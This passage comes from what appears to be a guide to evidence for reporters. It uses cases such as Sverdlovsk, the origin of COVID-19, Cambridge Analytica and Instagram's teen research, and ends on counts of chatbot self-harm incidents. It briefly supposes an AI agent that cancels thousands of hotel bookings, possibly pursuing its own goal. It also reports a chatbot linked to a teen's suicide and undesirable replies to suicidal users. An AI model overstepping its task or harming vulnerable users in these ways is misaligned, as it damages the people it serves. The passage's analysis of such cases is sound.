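Reporters reached the city before the foreign scientists did. In 1990 the Russian weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* called for an investigation, and Russian papers began to interview local doctors who doubted the meat story. By August 1991 Peter Gumbel, the Moscow correspondent of *The Wall Street Journal*, had visited twice. He spoke to doctors, vets, factory workers and victims' families, and he found 43 graves. Two doctors told him they had unpublished findings that contradicted the official account, but they would not show him the findings.

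Gumbel also went to Aramil, the village where a factory had supposedly made the contaminated animal feed that started the outbreak. People there told him that no such factory existed. The apparent flaw in the Soviet account may have been Meselson's mistake. Meselson had named Aramil in his article, but when he checked his notes, he could not confirm that any Soviet doctor had told him the feed came from a factory there.

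Meselson told Gumbel that the evidence still favoured the meat explanation. The victims lived close together near Compound 19, but Meselson suggested that the illegal meat sellers might have traded in that part of the city. That August, Gumbel had found several discrepancies but had no proof either way. His newspaper published his work in October.

### What ruled out the meat

The Soviet Union collapsed two months later. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, had run the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that a military programme caused the outbreak, but he gave no details. Meselson took a team to the city that June and again in 1993, and published the findings with Guillemin and other colleagues in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994).

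The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team began with a list of 68 people who had died, which the Russian government had drawn up to compensate their families. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist and Meselson's wife, directed interviews with relatives, friends and survivors. The team most needed to know where each victim had been during the day in the first week of April.

Of the 66 patients whom the team could place, 60 had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long that ran south from Compound 19. Five of those 60 neither lived nor regularly worked in the area, but they had attended daytime classes for military reservists at the army base beside Compound 19, starting on Monday, April 2. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and seldom blew that way again in April. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km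 away.

| Evidence | If people ate bad meat | If spores blew out of Compound 19 |
|---|---|---|
| New cases for six weeks | Expected | Seemingly impossible, if anthrax develops within a week |
| Victims close together in the south of the city | Possible, if the sellers traded there | Expected |
| Almost no children among the victims | Soviet doctors said that children ate inspected meat at school | Unexplained |
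| Damage between the lungs in the autopsy material | Hard to explain | Expected |
| Reservists from elsewhere who spent their days beside Compound 19 | A coincidence | Expected |
| Sick animals in a line that matched the wind on April 2 | A coincidence | Expected |

The first three rows show roughly the evidence Western scientists had in the 1980s, which favours the meat explanation. The photographs of intestines also supported that explanation, but Soviet doctors had chosen them. The evidence in the last three rows settled the question. It came from pathologists, family interviews, weather records and vets.

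Invented figures can show why these later findings counted for so much more. Suppose a reporter thinks the two explanations are equally likely. If victims live close together in 60% of meat outbreaks and 90% of leaks, finding that pattern should raise the reporter's estimate of the chance of a leak only from 50% to 60%. If the locations of victims and animals line up with the wind in 2% of meat outbreaks and 80% of leaks, finding that pattern should raise the estimate from 50% to about 98%.

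Experiments on monkeys, some of them from the 1950s, had found that anthrax spores can survive in the lungs for weeks and that illness can begin up to about 90 days after exposure. A single release could therefore account for all six weeks of new cases. The six weeks had seemed to rule out a leak because anthrax was believed to develop within days, but that belief rested on very few human cases. American intelligence analysts had made the same mistake as Meselson about how quickly the disease develops, so they assumed that the later victims must have eaten meat from animals that the cloud had infected.

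Meselson called the new study "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The study proved where the spores came from, but not what Compound 19 was doing with them. His team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had escaped, an amount that could have come from permitted defensive research. American specialists thought it must have been pounds. A retired Soviet counterintelligence officer said a technician had forgotten to replace a filter, but Meselson told Statecraft he did not know whether this was true.

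People in Sverdlovsk had been better informed. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher there in 1979, said in an article reprinted by NWA Online that he immediately knew the food explanation was "utter nonsense". But foreigners could not enter the city, and the KGB had taken records from his office, so the Western scientists relied on the few Soviet doctors the government allowed to travel.

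### A reporter's question about Wuhan

COVID-19 appeared in late 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a market that sold live animals and an institute that studied bat coronaviruses. Many scientists thought that the virus had passed from animals to people, probably at the market. The claim that it came from the institute has at least three versions. Researchers might have collected a natural virus that escaped by accident, they might have altered a virus before it escaped, or China might have deliberately released it as a weapon. Evidence against one version may not count against the others.

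Donald G. McNeil Jr., a science reporter at *The New York Times*, asked about the laboratory very early. Around February 6, 2020, he emailed scientists who were advising Anthony Fauci, the head of the American government's infectious disease institute. An editor had heard from a government source that officials were seriously investigating the laboratory. McNeil mentioned the "silly conspiracy theories" in circulation and asked whether the virus could possibly have come from there. The fullest account is *Covid-19 origins* (Edwards, 2023), an investigation for the British trade magazine *Press Gazette* that drew on 20 journalists and nearly 4,000 pages of leaked and released documents. Edwards mostly sympathizes with the reporters who pursued the laboratory leak theory.

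Four days earlier, some of these scientists had thought a laboratory release quite possible. Jeremy Farrar, the director of the Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, wrote that he was "honestly at 50" on a scale from 0 for nature to 100 for a release. He reported that Mike Farzan of Harvard Medical School put an accidental release at 60% or 70%. Kristian Andersen, a geneticist at Scripps Research in California, told colleagues that both explanations were plausible and deserved equal weight at the outset.

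Edwards writes that the scientists discussed how to answer McNeil and decided not to share their suspicions. In a draft reply, Andersen called rumours of a laboratory strain "demonstratively false". McNeil later admitted that he had been too quick to dismiss the idea of a leak, and told Edwards that he was "startled" to learn in 2023 what the scientists had been saying to one another.

### Two papers and an undeclared interest

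Other reporters found the same answer in print. In February 2020 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a statement in which 27 scientists condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that covid-19 does not have a natural origin". In March Andersen and four colleagues wrote in *Nature Medicine* that the virus was "not a laboratory construct or a purposefully manipulated virus".

That sentence rejects the second and third versions of the leak. The paper accepted that the first version, the escape of a natural virus, was possible, but called a natural origin a "much stronger and more parsimonious" explanation. Many reporters wrote that scientists had debunked the laboratory theory, when it would have been more accurate to write that they had ruled out engineering and thought an accident unlikely.

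The *Lancet* statement declared no competing interests. One signatory, Peter Daszak, ran EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that had passed at least $600,000 in public grants to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Emails released in November 2020 showed that he had organised the statement. In one, quoted in a 2021 feature in *The BMJ*, he told potential signatories that the statement would "not be identifiable as coming from any one organization or person". *The Lancet* published a fuller declaration of his interests in June 2021, 16 months after the statement.

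Reporters could have discovered the connection without the emails. Daszak and Shi Zhengli, who led the Wuhan institute's work on bat coronaviruses, had written at least five papers on coronaviruses together before 2020. A search for their names would have turned these up in minutes. That would have given a reporter reason to call somebody else as well, though it would not have shown that Daszak was wrong.

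The 27 names also looked like stronger evidence than they were. All 27 scientists had signed a text that one person sent round, so the number of signatures was a poor guide to how many of them had checked its claims.

### Trump and the turn of May 2021

In late April 2020 President Trump said, without offering evidence, that he believed the virus might have come from the Wuhan laboratory. He also called it "kung flu". Several reporters told Edwards that from then on, anyone who wanted to look into the laboratory risked seeming to side with Trump or with racists. In June 2020 editors turned down an article on the subject by the writer Nicholson Baker. Baker said part of him was relieved, because he "didn't want to feed the crazies". *New York* magazine published the article seven months later.

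Kelly McBride, a journalism ethics specialist, told Poynter (2021) that many journalists had admitted to her that they disregarded the lab-leak theory because Trump was promoting it. This was an understandable mistake, since Trump had made many false claims. But if he would have blamed a Chinese laboratory whether or not it was responsible, his claim was not evidence for or against a leak.

Coverage changed abruptly in May 2021. On May 5 Nicholas Wade, who had described Meselson's mistake over Sverdlovsk in 1994, published a long essay arguing that a leak explained the facts better than a natural origin did. Nine days later, 18 scientists writing in the journal *Science* called for a proper investigation of both possibilities. On May 23 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that, according to American intelligence, three workers at the institute had sought hospital care in November 2019. On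 May 26 President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to examine the question again.

Rozado (2021), in *Prevalence in News Media of Two Competing Hypotheses about COVID-19 Origins*, measured the change. He counted words connected with each explanation in popular news outlets' articles and divided by all the words those outlets published, so that a busy month would not distort the result. Terms for a natural origin, such as the names of possible host animals, peaked between February and April 2020 and then declined. Terms for a laboratory leak were largely absent for most of 2020. They rose through May 2021, peaked in the last week of that month and fell gradually in June. Much of the rise came from Fox News, the *New York Post*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*, while some other outlets had no spike.

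Rozado suggests that Wade's essay may have set off the change, because leak terms were significantly more common in the 14 days after it than in the 14 days before. But the *Science* letter appeared during the later period, so the test cannot separate its effect from the essay's. Word counts also cannot distinguish articles that take the leak idea seriously from articles that mock it. The near absence of leak terms in 2020 is therefore the more useful finding, because it means most outlets were not even arguing against the idea.

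The shift in May came with very little new evidence about the virus. Jon Allsop pointed out in CJR the following month that nobody had produced direct evidence of a leak. The *Journal*'s sources disagreed about the quality of the intelligence on the three workers, whose symptoms also fitted ordinary seasonal illness. Allsop thought the press had been wrong to dismiss the possibility of a leak, but objected to the new tone of vindication. Scientists had asked for an open-minded investigation, and some commentators wrote as though it had already found evidence of a leak.

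### Source capture or a change of mind

Josh Rogin, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, blames source capture. He told Edwards that McNeil's best sources were Fauci and Daszak, and that McNeil believed them because he trusted them. McNeil has written that he had known both men for years and was offended by attacks on them. In *The BMJ*'s feature, Wade makes the broader charge that science reporters see their job as explaining science and so question their sources less than other reporters do.

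Jon Cohen, a senior correspondent at *Science* who does not favour the leak theory, gives a different account of the scientists. He told Edwards that the people who first worried about a leak had not studied coronaviruses. Farrar arranged a call with specialists who had studied them for decades, and they explained why the evidence did not support the worry. On this account, the scientists were right to change their minds, because people who knew more had given them a reason.

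Cohen may well be right about that, but the timeline is tight. The BMJ puts Farrar's call on February 1, and it had not settled the matter for Farrar or Andersen, who wrote their even-handed messages on February 2. Andersen would therefore have had to change his mind in the four days before he drafted his reply to McNeil. New arguments could have persuaded him, but they could hardly have made a rumour demonstrably false when nobody outside China had seen the laboratory's records.

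The two accounts are also compatible. The scientists could have honestly come to favour a natural origin and then overstated their certainty to a reporter, perhaps because they feared feeding conspiracy theories. McNeil could have believed them because they were the leading experts, with friendship making it a little easier. Source capture is hard to prove in a single case, because a reporter who trusts a good source for good reasons behaves much like one who has lost his independence.

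Cohen's criticism of the two papers is especially credible because he broadly agrees with their conclusion. He told Edwards that both would have been stronger with an explanation of how a laboratory origin could be possible without a conspiracy.

*The New York Times* told Edwards that it had covered every angle of the story and took no institutional position on the origin. *The Economist* said it had turned down Wade's essay because its own staff were already looking into the question.

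### Whether outsiders did better

Several of Edwards's sources believe science reporters failed and outsiders had to do their work. Some of the outsiders' reporting was impressive. In April 2020 Rogin published American diplomatic cables from 2018, in which officials worried that the Wuhan laboratory had too few trained staff to operate safely. The investigative team at *The Sunday Times* began publishing on the laboratory's history that July. George Arbuthnott, its deputy editor, said the team had first assumed the eminent scientists were right. It interviewed Daszak early on, asked him to explain the natural origin, and found that he could not back up his claim that the alternative was a conspiracy theory.

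But the division between insiders and outsiders is less clear than the critics suggest. On January 31, 2020, ten weeks before Rogin's column, Cohen, a specialist, reported that concerns about the institute predated the outbreak. McNeil asked the right question in the first week of February. Wade had written for the science desk of *The New York Times* for 30 years.

The outsiders' advantage seems to have been that they had sources other than virologists. Rogin's information came from diplomats, whom a reporter covering viruses has little reason to know. Investigators without such a source could be misled too. Emily Kopp, of the campaign group US Right to Know, said that she interviewed several experts before learning from released documents that they had been in touch with one another, and with EcoHealth Alliance, about how to suppress such stories. Cohen rejects the word "suppress", but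 Kopp's interviews were less independent than she had thought.

Outsiders also made mistakes. The émigré press was right about a leak at Sverdlovsk, but it reported an explosion that does not seem to have happened and put the death toll about 15 times too high. In the argument over the origin of COVID-19, politicians and commentators confused the idea of a laboratory accident with the claim that China had made a weapon, which helped to discredit both. The columnists who wrote in June 2021 as if a leak had been proved were overconfident in the same way as the reporters they were criticising.

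Edwards's list of successful outsiders also has a selection problem, because it consists mostly of people who pursued the possibility of a laboratory leak and later got credit for it. Nobody has counted the outsiders who spent 2020 pursuing theories that came to nothing, so the rate of false alarms among outsiders is unknown.

One study compares types of reporter directly, though on a narrower question. *Telling stories about the origins of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a Harvard discussion paper that has had no formal review, examined 103 articles about the World Health Organization's visit to Wuhan in early 2021. Medical and science journalists, and foreign correspondents based in China, appeared less negative about China than other reporters did.

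The paper treats this as a sign that these journalists understood the subject or the country better. Rogin could read the same result as more source capture. Measuring tone cannot show which reading is right, because a negative story about a government withholding data may be accurate.

The paper's BBC example is more useful. A duty reporter who specialised in neither China nor COVID-19 made a radio item from a Reuters recording and, apparently, an article in *The New York Times*. The presenter said in the introduction that, according to some of the visiting scientists, China had been uncooperative and withheld information. In the recording, one of them said, "we would have liked, I guess, to have seen the raw data". Another had already complained publicly that newspapers were twisting the team's quotes. The paper objects that the BBC put Daszak's favourable view of the visit last, but his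 organisation had made payments to the institute, which was a good reason not to put it first.

### Where the origin question stands

In 2025, official bodies still disagreed about the origin of COVID-19. That January the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. In June an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence pointed towards animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not supplied the information needed. Scientists were divided as well. CJR reported in June 2024 on a survey of more than 150 virologists, epidemiologists and other researchers, in which a slim majority thought a natural origin was more likely.

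Readers can judge the coverage without knowing where the virus came from. In the spring of 2020 nobody had evidence that excluded a laboratory accident, so an article that called the idea "debunked" was wrong about the evidence, even if the virus came from the market. Similarly, new proof of a leak would not make a 2021 column that announced one any better supported when it was published. Newsrooms could have corrected both kinds of article at the time by describing what was known.

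### Questions for an expert

The most useful question for an expert who rejects an explanation is what evidence rules it out. McNeil asked Andersen, "Is there any possibility?", which is easy to dismiss. He could have asked how the virus would look different if a natural sample had escaped from a laboratory. The correct answer was probably that an unmodified virus would look much the same. The evidence would then have to come from the laboratory's records, which nobody could inspect.

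It also helps to ask scientists how likely they think a leak is, on a scale of 0 to 100, and whether that number has changed. A scientist who says 50 on Sunday may say 20 by Thursday, and the reporter needs to know both figures and what happened in between. The scientist can refuse to answer or give a misleading figure. But a specific figure is harder to defend later than a phrase like "conspiracy theory", so people may choose it more carefully.

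Checking an expert for conflicts of interest takes about an hour. The reporter can look up the expert's co-authors, grants, employer and shareholdings, and ask who drafted any joint statement. She should ask the expert to respond to whatever she finds before printing it. Edwards describes a biologist, Alice Hughes, who declared no conflict of interest while arguing for a natural origin, although she had written a paper with researchers from the Wuhan institute. Hughes replied that a Chinese collaborator had added them to the author list and that she had not known where they worked.

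A source's stake in the question is a reason to look for independent evidence, whichever side the source is on. US Right to Know campaigns on the subject, and some of the biosafety experts who found a leak plausible had been warning about such research for years. Their warnings might reflect expertise, or might have made them too ready to see a leak, and a reporter cannot tell which from a list of their affiliations.

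Experts in neighbouring fields can often answer parts of a question that the obvious experts can't. Virologists can say whether a genome looks engineered, but they may know little about how often laboratories have accidents. Alison Young's reporting had already shown that such accidents were a real problem. Milton Leitenberg, a specialist in biological weapons, wrote about them and the Wuhan laboratory in 2020. In January 2021 he sent a 600-word memo to a journalist at *The New York Times*, who passed it to editors. Leitenberg told Edwards that nothing came of it.

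When a politician has taken up a claim, a reporter can restate it in its most modest form, without the politician's name, and ask experts about that version. For example, "Trump says China made the virus" becomes "a worker at the institute may have caught a natural virus from a sample". Allsop argues that coverage should still include the politics, because it matters who is promoting a claim and what they want from it. That is right, but reporters need separate evidence for Trump's motives and the laboratory's safety record.

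### Experts on AI

Experts' conflicts of interest are a sharper problem for reporters who cover AI than for those who cover virology. Many of the people who best understand a particular AI model work for the company that sells it and may own shares in it. Others work for groups that have publicly committed to a view, such as that AI could cause a catastrophe or that such fears distract from present harms. A rule against quoting anyone with an interest would exclude most knowledgeable sources.

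In the earlier travel company example, an AI agent appears to have cancelled 31,000 hotel bookings in 18 minutes. Suppose a scientist at the model's developer says the travel company must have given the agent a bad instruction, while a researcher at a group that wants to slow AI development says the agent was pursuing a goal of its own. Each explanation suits the person who offers it, and neither has seen the logs.

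| Expert | What they can probably judge | What the reporter should ask them |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist at the model's developer | How the model usually responds to unclear instructions | Do you own shares, and did the company approve this answer? |
| Researcher at the group that wants to slow AI | Which known failures look similar | What evidence would persuade you that an employee was to blame? |
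| University computer scientist | Whether published tests have found this behaviour | Who pays for your research and your computing time? |
| Consultant who sells protection against hidden instructions | Whether an outsider could have misled the agent | How often do you investigate a case and find no attack? |
| Database manager at an unrelated hotel chain | Whether an ordinary software fault could do this | Does your chain compete with this company or buy from the same supplier? |

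The last expert may be the most helpful, but is the one a technology reporter is least likely to call. AI specialists tend to look for an explanation in the AI. Someone who has run booking systems for 20 years may know how a faulty update can cancel thousands of reservations without any AI involved, and what traces it leaves.

The reporter should then go back to the first two sources and ask each what the logs would contain if the other were right. If they agree on what the logs would show, she has a test she can publish and press the travel company to carry out.

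The reporter should also ask each expert what they looked at, because five researchers who have all read the same post don't independently confirm what it says.

Suppose a senator who wants to ban AI agents says on television that this one "went rogue", and the developer's chief executive calls that hysteria. The reporter can cover the argument, but the senator's speech contains no information about the bookings, so she still needs the logs.

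## Measuring harm that builds up slowly: social media and chatbots

When reporters suspect that a product has slowly made its users ill, they have no specific date to work from. By contrast, the flash crash took minutes, and Meselson's team could trace the Sverdlovsk release to a single Monday.

Suppose a 15-year-old becomes depressed over two years in which she spends three hours a day on Instagram. The harm built up gradually, so there was no single event for a newspaper to report. She also slept badly, changed schools and lost a close friend, so neither she nor her doctor can say how much Instagram contributed. The company has records of which posts it showed her and could compare her with millions of other girls, but a reporter can't see those records. Her case would probably fail several of the filters an incident must pass before anyone records it.

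Gradual harm has no single date, so newsrooms tend to cover it when a specific event occurs, such as a leak, a lawsuit, a death or an official warning. The timing and amount of coverage then depend on that event and can be a poor guide to the harm.

### Cambridge Analytica, reported twice

On December 11, 2015, *The Guardian* reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using Facebook data on tens of millions of people, most of whom had never agreed to share it. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, had paid people about a dollar each to take a personality quiz on Facebook. His app collected data on them and their Facebook friends. He used the pages the friends had "liked" to predict their personalities, so that Cambridge Analytica could aim political adverts at them.

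The article contained the central fact of what became a worldwide scandal 27 months later, but its headline was about Ted Cruz, a client of the firm who was running for the Republican presidential nomination. Other outlets also treated it as a campaign story. In *Ted Cruz's Secret Weapon*, Leswing (2015) told *Fortune*'s readers that most of the friends had never given permission. He also covered what Cruz had paid ($750,000) and whether Republicans were catching up with Democrats in using data. That was a sensible way to cover an election, but it gave readers with no interest in Cruz little reason to wonder whether Kogan had their data.

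Facebook's silence helped limit coverage of the story. SEC (2019), a legal complaint against the company, alleges that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica privately confirmed the transfer within days of the article. Facebook told them to delete the data and did not tell the public. When reporters asked about Facebook's investigation in March 2017, its press office replied that it "has not uncovered anything that suggests wrongdoing". Facebook later agreed to pay $100 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the law firm Hunton.

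In March 2018 *The New York Times* and *The Observer*, *The Guardian*'s Sunday sister paper, published a joint investigation, which CJR's *Facebook under fire following data-breach reports* (2018) summarised. The reporters now had a whistleblower, evidence that Cambridge Analytica had kept some of the data, and a link to a more famous client of the firm, President Trump. Carole Cadwalladr, a features writer at *The Observer*, said in GIJN's *In Conversation with Carole Cadwalladr* that writing at feature length had let her explain a complex story and tell it as a narrative.

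Facebook's shares fell 14% in a week, although most of the harm to people's privacy was almost three years old, because Kogan had finished handing over the data by May 2015. *The Guardian*'s 2015 article had evidently made little impression, since a federal appeals court later let shareholders argue that investors first learned in March 2018 that users did not fully control their data (Justia, *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc*, 2023).

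The reported number of people affected depended on whom the reporter counted. About 300,000 people used Kogan's app. By Facebook's estimate, the app collected data on up to 87 million people, or 290 for each user. Kogan passed data on about 30 million of them, all American voters, to Cambridge Analytica. An article that said the firm had obtained the data of 87 million people therefore overstated the number nearly threefold.

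### What the firm could do with the data

Cambridge Analytica's marketing made the story more frightening. The firm claimed to hold more than 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million American adults. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, examined 700 terabytes of material, much of it seized from the firm, and described a more ordinary business than the one Cambridge Analytica had advertised.

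ICO (2020), the regulator's closing letter to Parliament, says the 5,000 figure may have been an exaggeration. The largest dataset it lists had about 3,000 pieces of information on each of 100 million people. The firm mostly used free software and common data science methods. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not been used to train its models. Some of its staff doubted their bosses' public claims.

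The regulator also found that the firm had played no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early work on the membership data of UKIP, an anti-EU party. Kogan's data covered American voters, so it could not have helped in that campaign. GIJN had written in its 2018 introduction to the Cadwalladr interview that the firm "played a role in Brexit".

Some of the trade press then made the opposite mistake. A telecoms news site headlined its article *UK Information Commissioner confirms Cambridge Analytica was a storm in a teacup*. But the same letter from the commissioner records that Facebook was fined £500,000, that Cambridge Analytica's parent group was successfully prosecuted, and that its director, Alexander Nix, was banned from running companies for seven years. In a UK parliamentary hearing, an MP asked the commissioner why she had sent the letter instead of the final report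 she had promised.

Reporters needed to distinguish the claim that Kogan and the firm took people's data without permission, for which the evidence is strong, from the claim that the firm could use this data to change votes, which was never tested in the material the regulator described. To test it, the firm would have had to show its adverts to a random half of a group of voters and compare how the two halves voted. Without such a comparison, reporters could quote the firm's boasts but not treat them as evidence, and the firm had a commercial reason to make them.

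### Momo

In February 2019 many British parents heard about the "Momo challenge", in which a figure with bulging eyes and a stretched mouth was supposedly appearing in children's videos and messages and telling the children to hurt themselves. The figure was a sculpture by a Japanese special-effects company. A similar rumour had spread in Latin America the year before, when police in Argentina investigated a possible link to a girl's death but did not confirm one.

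The British scare over Momo seems to have begun with a warning that a mother posted in a local Facebook group near Bolton. Schools and police officers passed it on, newspapers reported their concern, and more schools then sent those articles to parents. On February 28 Jim Waterson reported in *The Guardian* that charities working on suicide prevention and child safety knew of no confirmed case of harm. One of them, the NSPCC, had received more calls about Momo from journalists than from parents. YouTube said it had seen no recent evidence of videos promoting the challenge.

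Unlike gradual harm, the Momo rumour had a face, a villain and an instruction that a child might obey that night. It also had official sources. The headline "Police warn parents about Momo" was accurate, and reporters usually have good reason to think that the police know something the public doesn't. In this case, the police were apparently repeating what people had posted online, so their warnings did not independently confirm the rumour, just as repetition did not confirm the 2010 rumour about a mistyped order.

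Because of the warnings, children who had never heard of Momo saw the picture, and the Samaritans, a suicide prevention charity, worried that the publicity itself could put vulnerable people at risk. An editor might still argue that printing the warning is safer, because if the story is true, a child could die as a result of a delay. A newspaper could have advised parents to talk to their children about anything frightening they had seen online, which is useful whether or not Momo exists. Before printing more than that, a reporter should have asked whoever issued the warning whether they knew of a child who had been harmed, and how they knew.

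### One in three of which girls?

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing the Facebook Files, a series based on documents that a whistleblower had taken from Facebook, which owns Instagram and renamed itself Meta later that year. In an article on teenagers, The Wall Street Journal (2021) quoted a slide from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The newspaper added that the slide summarised research on girls "who experience the issues". A reader could easily miss that clause, which means the figure applies only to those girls and not to all teenage girls.

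Facebook then released the slides with its own notes as *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*. According to the notes, researchers asked each user six yes-or-no questions, chosen at random from a longer list, about hard experiences in the past 30 days. These included loneliness, family stress and body image, and did not have to involve Instagram. If a user answered yes to at least one question, researchers asked whether Instagram had made one of those experiences better, made it worse or had no impact.

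Fewer than 150 teenage girls in six countries answered the follow-up on body image. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, the company's reply to the newspaper, Raychoudhury (2021) reports that 22% of them said Instagram made their body image issues better and 45.5% said it had no impact. That leaves 32.5% who said it made them worse, so "one in three teen girls" referred to fewer than 50 girls. Even a random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of at least seven percentage points, and this sample was not random.

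Suppose 400 out of 1,000 girls have body image problems and 32.5% of those 400 blame Instagram. That is 130 girls, or 13% of the 1,000. But 13% would not be a reliable figure for all girls either, because the researchers never asked the other 600 how Instagram affected their body image.

The newspaper and the company also gave different figures for suicidal thoughts, and both could be right because they were percentages of different groups. The Wall Street Journal reported that, among teenagers who had such thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. The company's figure, from Raychoudhury, was about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed, or roughly 26 out of 2,605. Even that lower rate would mean 100,000 such cases among 10 million teenagers.

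Meta's main objection was sound. The survey recorded what users believed about Instagram, and a girl cannot know how she would have felt without it. The newspaper's statement that researchers had found Instagram "harmful for a sizable percentage" of young users was therefore too strong. But Meta made the same mistake. Raychoudhury wrote that the study "did not measure causal relationships", then used it to argue that Instagram "helps many teens", citing the 11 of 12 issues on which more girls said it made things better than worse.

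The company's own researchers had also written the slide's headline, which a note on the released version calls "myopic". Until the leak, nobody outside the company could check the wording against the survey. *Research on Instagram and teens*, a summary of six of the leaked studies by the campaign group Fairplay, rejects the claim that the newspaper misrepresented the research.

A later internal Meta study, revealed in Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025), gave reporters better evidence. It compared what different teenagers saw on Instagram. According to the Oman Observer, the researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year, and 223 said Instagram often made them feel worse about their bodies. Posts that focused on bodies or disordered eating made up 10.5% of what those 223 saw, compared with 3.3% for the others.

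This study has a known total and a comparison group, but it can't show whether the posts made the teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers lingered on such posts until Instagram's software showed them more. Meta could find out by removing such posts from the feeds of a random half of a group and asking everyone the same questions a few months later. An outside researcher would need the company's cooperation, because Meta controls the feed.

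### What researchers and juries have decided

Researchers outside the companies have relied heavily on surveys of how long teenagers spend online and how they feel. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being (*The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*). Knowing a teenager's screen time therefore barely helps to predict how happy she is.

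Experiments can separate cause from effect. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 to study its effect. Students' mental health worsened by a similarly small amount after Facebook arrived. Neither study examined teenagers using today's apps.

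Researchers disagree mainly over what these small averages mean. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage mental illness. He argues that an experiment that takes one girl off Instagram leaves her friends on it, so it cannot measure what happened when a whole generation moved its social life there. Candice Odgers, who studies adolescents, replied in *Nature* that most of the evidence is correlational and that troubled teenagers may simply use social media more. A committee of the US National Academies had concluded in late 2023 that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

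An app can also seriously harm some people even if its average effect is small. If it makes 5% of its users worse by a full standard deviation and has no effect on the other 95%, the average falls by only 0.05 standard deviations, and a survey might find almost nothing. But researchers would also find an average near zero if the app harmed nobody, so Haidt's side still needs to identify the users who got worse and show that the app caused their problems.

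In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google to blame for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child, and awarded her $6 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). It was one of two such decisions in two days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

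The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence harmed this woman. It did not have to estimate how many other people they had harmed, and could not have done so. Michigan Public nevertheless described the verdict as holding Silicon Valley accountable for "fueling a youth mental health crisis", which is a claim about millions of people. The verdict itself is compatible with the small average effects researchers have found.

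### How two chatbot deaths became 110,025 harms

Chatbots can also cause harm gradually. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024 after months of conversation with a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner. They point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold. A reporter with only one screenshot may therefore miss the problem.

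Mengesha and colleagues examined whether chatbots in the United States were encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, in more conversations than before. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that the 2024 entries involved two harms and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025.

A headline based on these figures, such as "Chatbot harm rises at least 5,000-fold in a year", would be misleading. The two entries for 2024 were both individual suicides, but nearly all of the increase in 2025 came from two composite reports, which describe a general pattern. One was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The other assessed chatbot characters, found on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide.

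The 2025 total adds together different things: people who were harmed, users who may have been at risk, chatbot characters that might have harmed somebody, and test findings. OpenAI's statement is particularly hard to count as harm, because a user can tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and get a helpful answer.

The timing of the apparent jump is misleading too. OpenAI published its figures in October 2025. If it had published similar figures a year earlier, much of the jump could have appeared in 2024, even if the chatbot's behavior had been the same. A reporter who saw only the totals would have mistaken the disclosure for a rise in injuries.

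Matching entries in the OECD's monitor also rose, from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025. Removing composite reports and duplicates left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Many duplicates arise because the monitor groups articles only within a four-day window, so an article about a lawsuit months after a death can be recorded as a new incident.

### Turning a count into a rate

Many more people were using chatbots, so even a perfect count of harmful conversations would not show whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous. To find out, a reporter needs the rate of harm, which is the number of harms divided by the exposure (the number of people, uses or conversations in which the harm could have occurred).

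To estimate the exposure, Mengesha and colleagues first calculated roughly how many Americans used chatbots each week, based on published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, the share of those users in the United States, and ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic. They estimated that this number grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that percentage to every chatbot and every month, and added up the months.

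To work out what share of those conversations went badly, they used OpenAI's tests of its models to estimate that about 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
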